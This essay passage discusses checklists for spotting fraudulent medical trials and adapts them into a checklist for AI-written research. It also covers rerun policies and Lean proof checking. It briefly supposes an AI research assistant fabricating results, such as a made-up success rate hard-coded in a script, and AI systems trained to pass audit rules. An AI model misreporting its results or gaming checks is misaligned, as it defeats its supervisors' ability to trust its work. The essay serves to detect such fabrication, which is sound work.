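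The 21 checks cover retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, copied text or images, and the results. Eleven concern the results, including impossible means and variances, implausible baseline data, and contradictions between tables and text. bayesma, a software package for applying the tool, computes four of the checks automatically and leaves the rest to the reviewer.

Forty people tested a draft of INSPECT-SR, usually on about three trials each. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their judgements were reasonable. The test did not measure how many false trials the tool catches or how many sound ones it flags, so its likelihood ratio is unknown. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retractions to determine which trials are false, because journals' retraction decisions are partly arbitrary. They also say that INSPECT-SR is not a test for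 fraud.

Like TRACT, the tool has no numerical cut-off, for good reason. If each of the 21 checks wrongly flagged 5% of sound trials, and the checks were independent, 66% of sound trials would fail at least one check. Only about 8% would fail three or more, but a rule based on that count would treat a rounding error and a retraction as equally serious. Instead, two reviewers judge each trial separately, agree on a level of concern and record their reasons.

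### A checklist for AI-written papers

Many of the medical questions don't apply to an AI research assistant, which recruits no patients and usually needs no ethics committee. Most of the underlying concerns still do. Here is one possible translation:

| Question about a medical trial | Question about AI-written work |
|---|---|
| Did the team register the trial before it began? | Did someone save the plan, with a date, before the first run? |
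| Did the team recruit patients implausibly fast? | Could the hardware have done the work in the time reported? |
| Did every patient complete the trial? | Did every run succeed? |
| Are any means of whole-number data impossible? | Are any accuracies impossible for that number of test items? |
| Have journals retracted the team's other studies? | Has the same model failed audits on similar tasks? |
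| Do the tables contradict the text? | Does each number come from the experiment that the paper names? |

The biggest difference is that the reviewer can often ask for the code and run it. The four checks by Meng and colleagues, which cover the score, the task rules, the references and the method, could form the core of such a checklist. Each check compares the paper with something outside it, so the reviewer relies less on what looks plausible.

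A checklist also needs a "cannot tell" answer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn against treating a failure to verify a number as evidence that it is false, because most of the numbers their program could not certify did have a traceable source.

### What should a flag lead to?

The strongest objection to written rules is that they will lead reviewers to accuse honest people whose results happen to be unusual. The danger is real, since Klaassen's method flagged an open replication study. Rules could also discourage surprising findings. TRACT counts an effect much larger than earlier ones against a trial, so an ambitious researcher might decide that a modest result is safer. Both checklist teams recognise that forgers could use the questions to make more convincing fakes. Any rule will also lose some of its value once developers train AI systems against it.

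These objections are much weaker if the supervisor uses a flag only to decide what to rerun. Suppose a rerun costs $40 and would reveal a false result, and that an undetected false result would waste $4,000 of later work. The rerun is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the result is false exceeds 1%. A flag that raises this probability to 22% justifies a rerun, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation, because nearly four in five flagged papers would be sound. If 28% of the papers are false, even those that pass the check have an 11% chance of being false, so the supervisor should rerun them too.

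This policy does little harm to a genuine outlier, and a surprising result that holds up in a rerun becomes more convincing. But someone must also read the code, because a fabricated success rate written into the script would hold up in a rerun too.

Klaassen proposed a much harsher policy, under which a paper should be withdrawn if it is more likely than not to be fabricated. He describes this as giving the benefit of the doubt to science, whereas a criminal court would give it to the accused. The policy is sensible for an AI assistant's internal draft, since the supervisor can leave out a doubtful number without harming anyone. A published paper is different because withdrawing it could damage its human authors' reputations.

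In those cases, Simonsohn recommends looking for the same pattern in several of the author's studies and in similar work by others, and examining the raw data. He then advises contacting the authors privately, giving them ample time to respond, and taking any remaining suspicions only to the bodies responsible for investigating them. Weibel and colleagues sent 165 queries to the COVID-19 trials' authors and received only 35 replies, but these allowed them to clear 28 trials.

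### Where a proof checker replaces suspicion

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes do without likelihood ratios. Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The result of the check doesn't depend on how elegant the proof is, who wrote it or how often its author has been wrong.

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof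 has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

A false proof has practically no chance of passing Lean, so a proof that passes is almost certainly correct even if 99% of the AI system's attempts are wrong. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But that takes far less work than checking every step of the argument. If a proof fails, the theorem may still be true, because the proof may only have a small gap that someone can fill.

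Experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker, because their conclusions depend on what happened when they were run. Lean could verify the formula for the standard error of an accuracy, but not that a classifier answered the 400 questions. Arithmetic checks on published scores come closest, but they can only show that a number is impossible. To confirm that a number is real, someone still has to trace it to a record of the experiment or run the experiment again.
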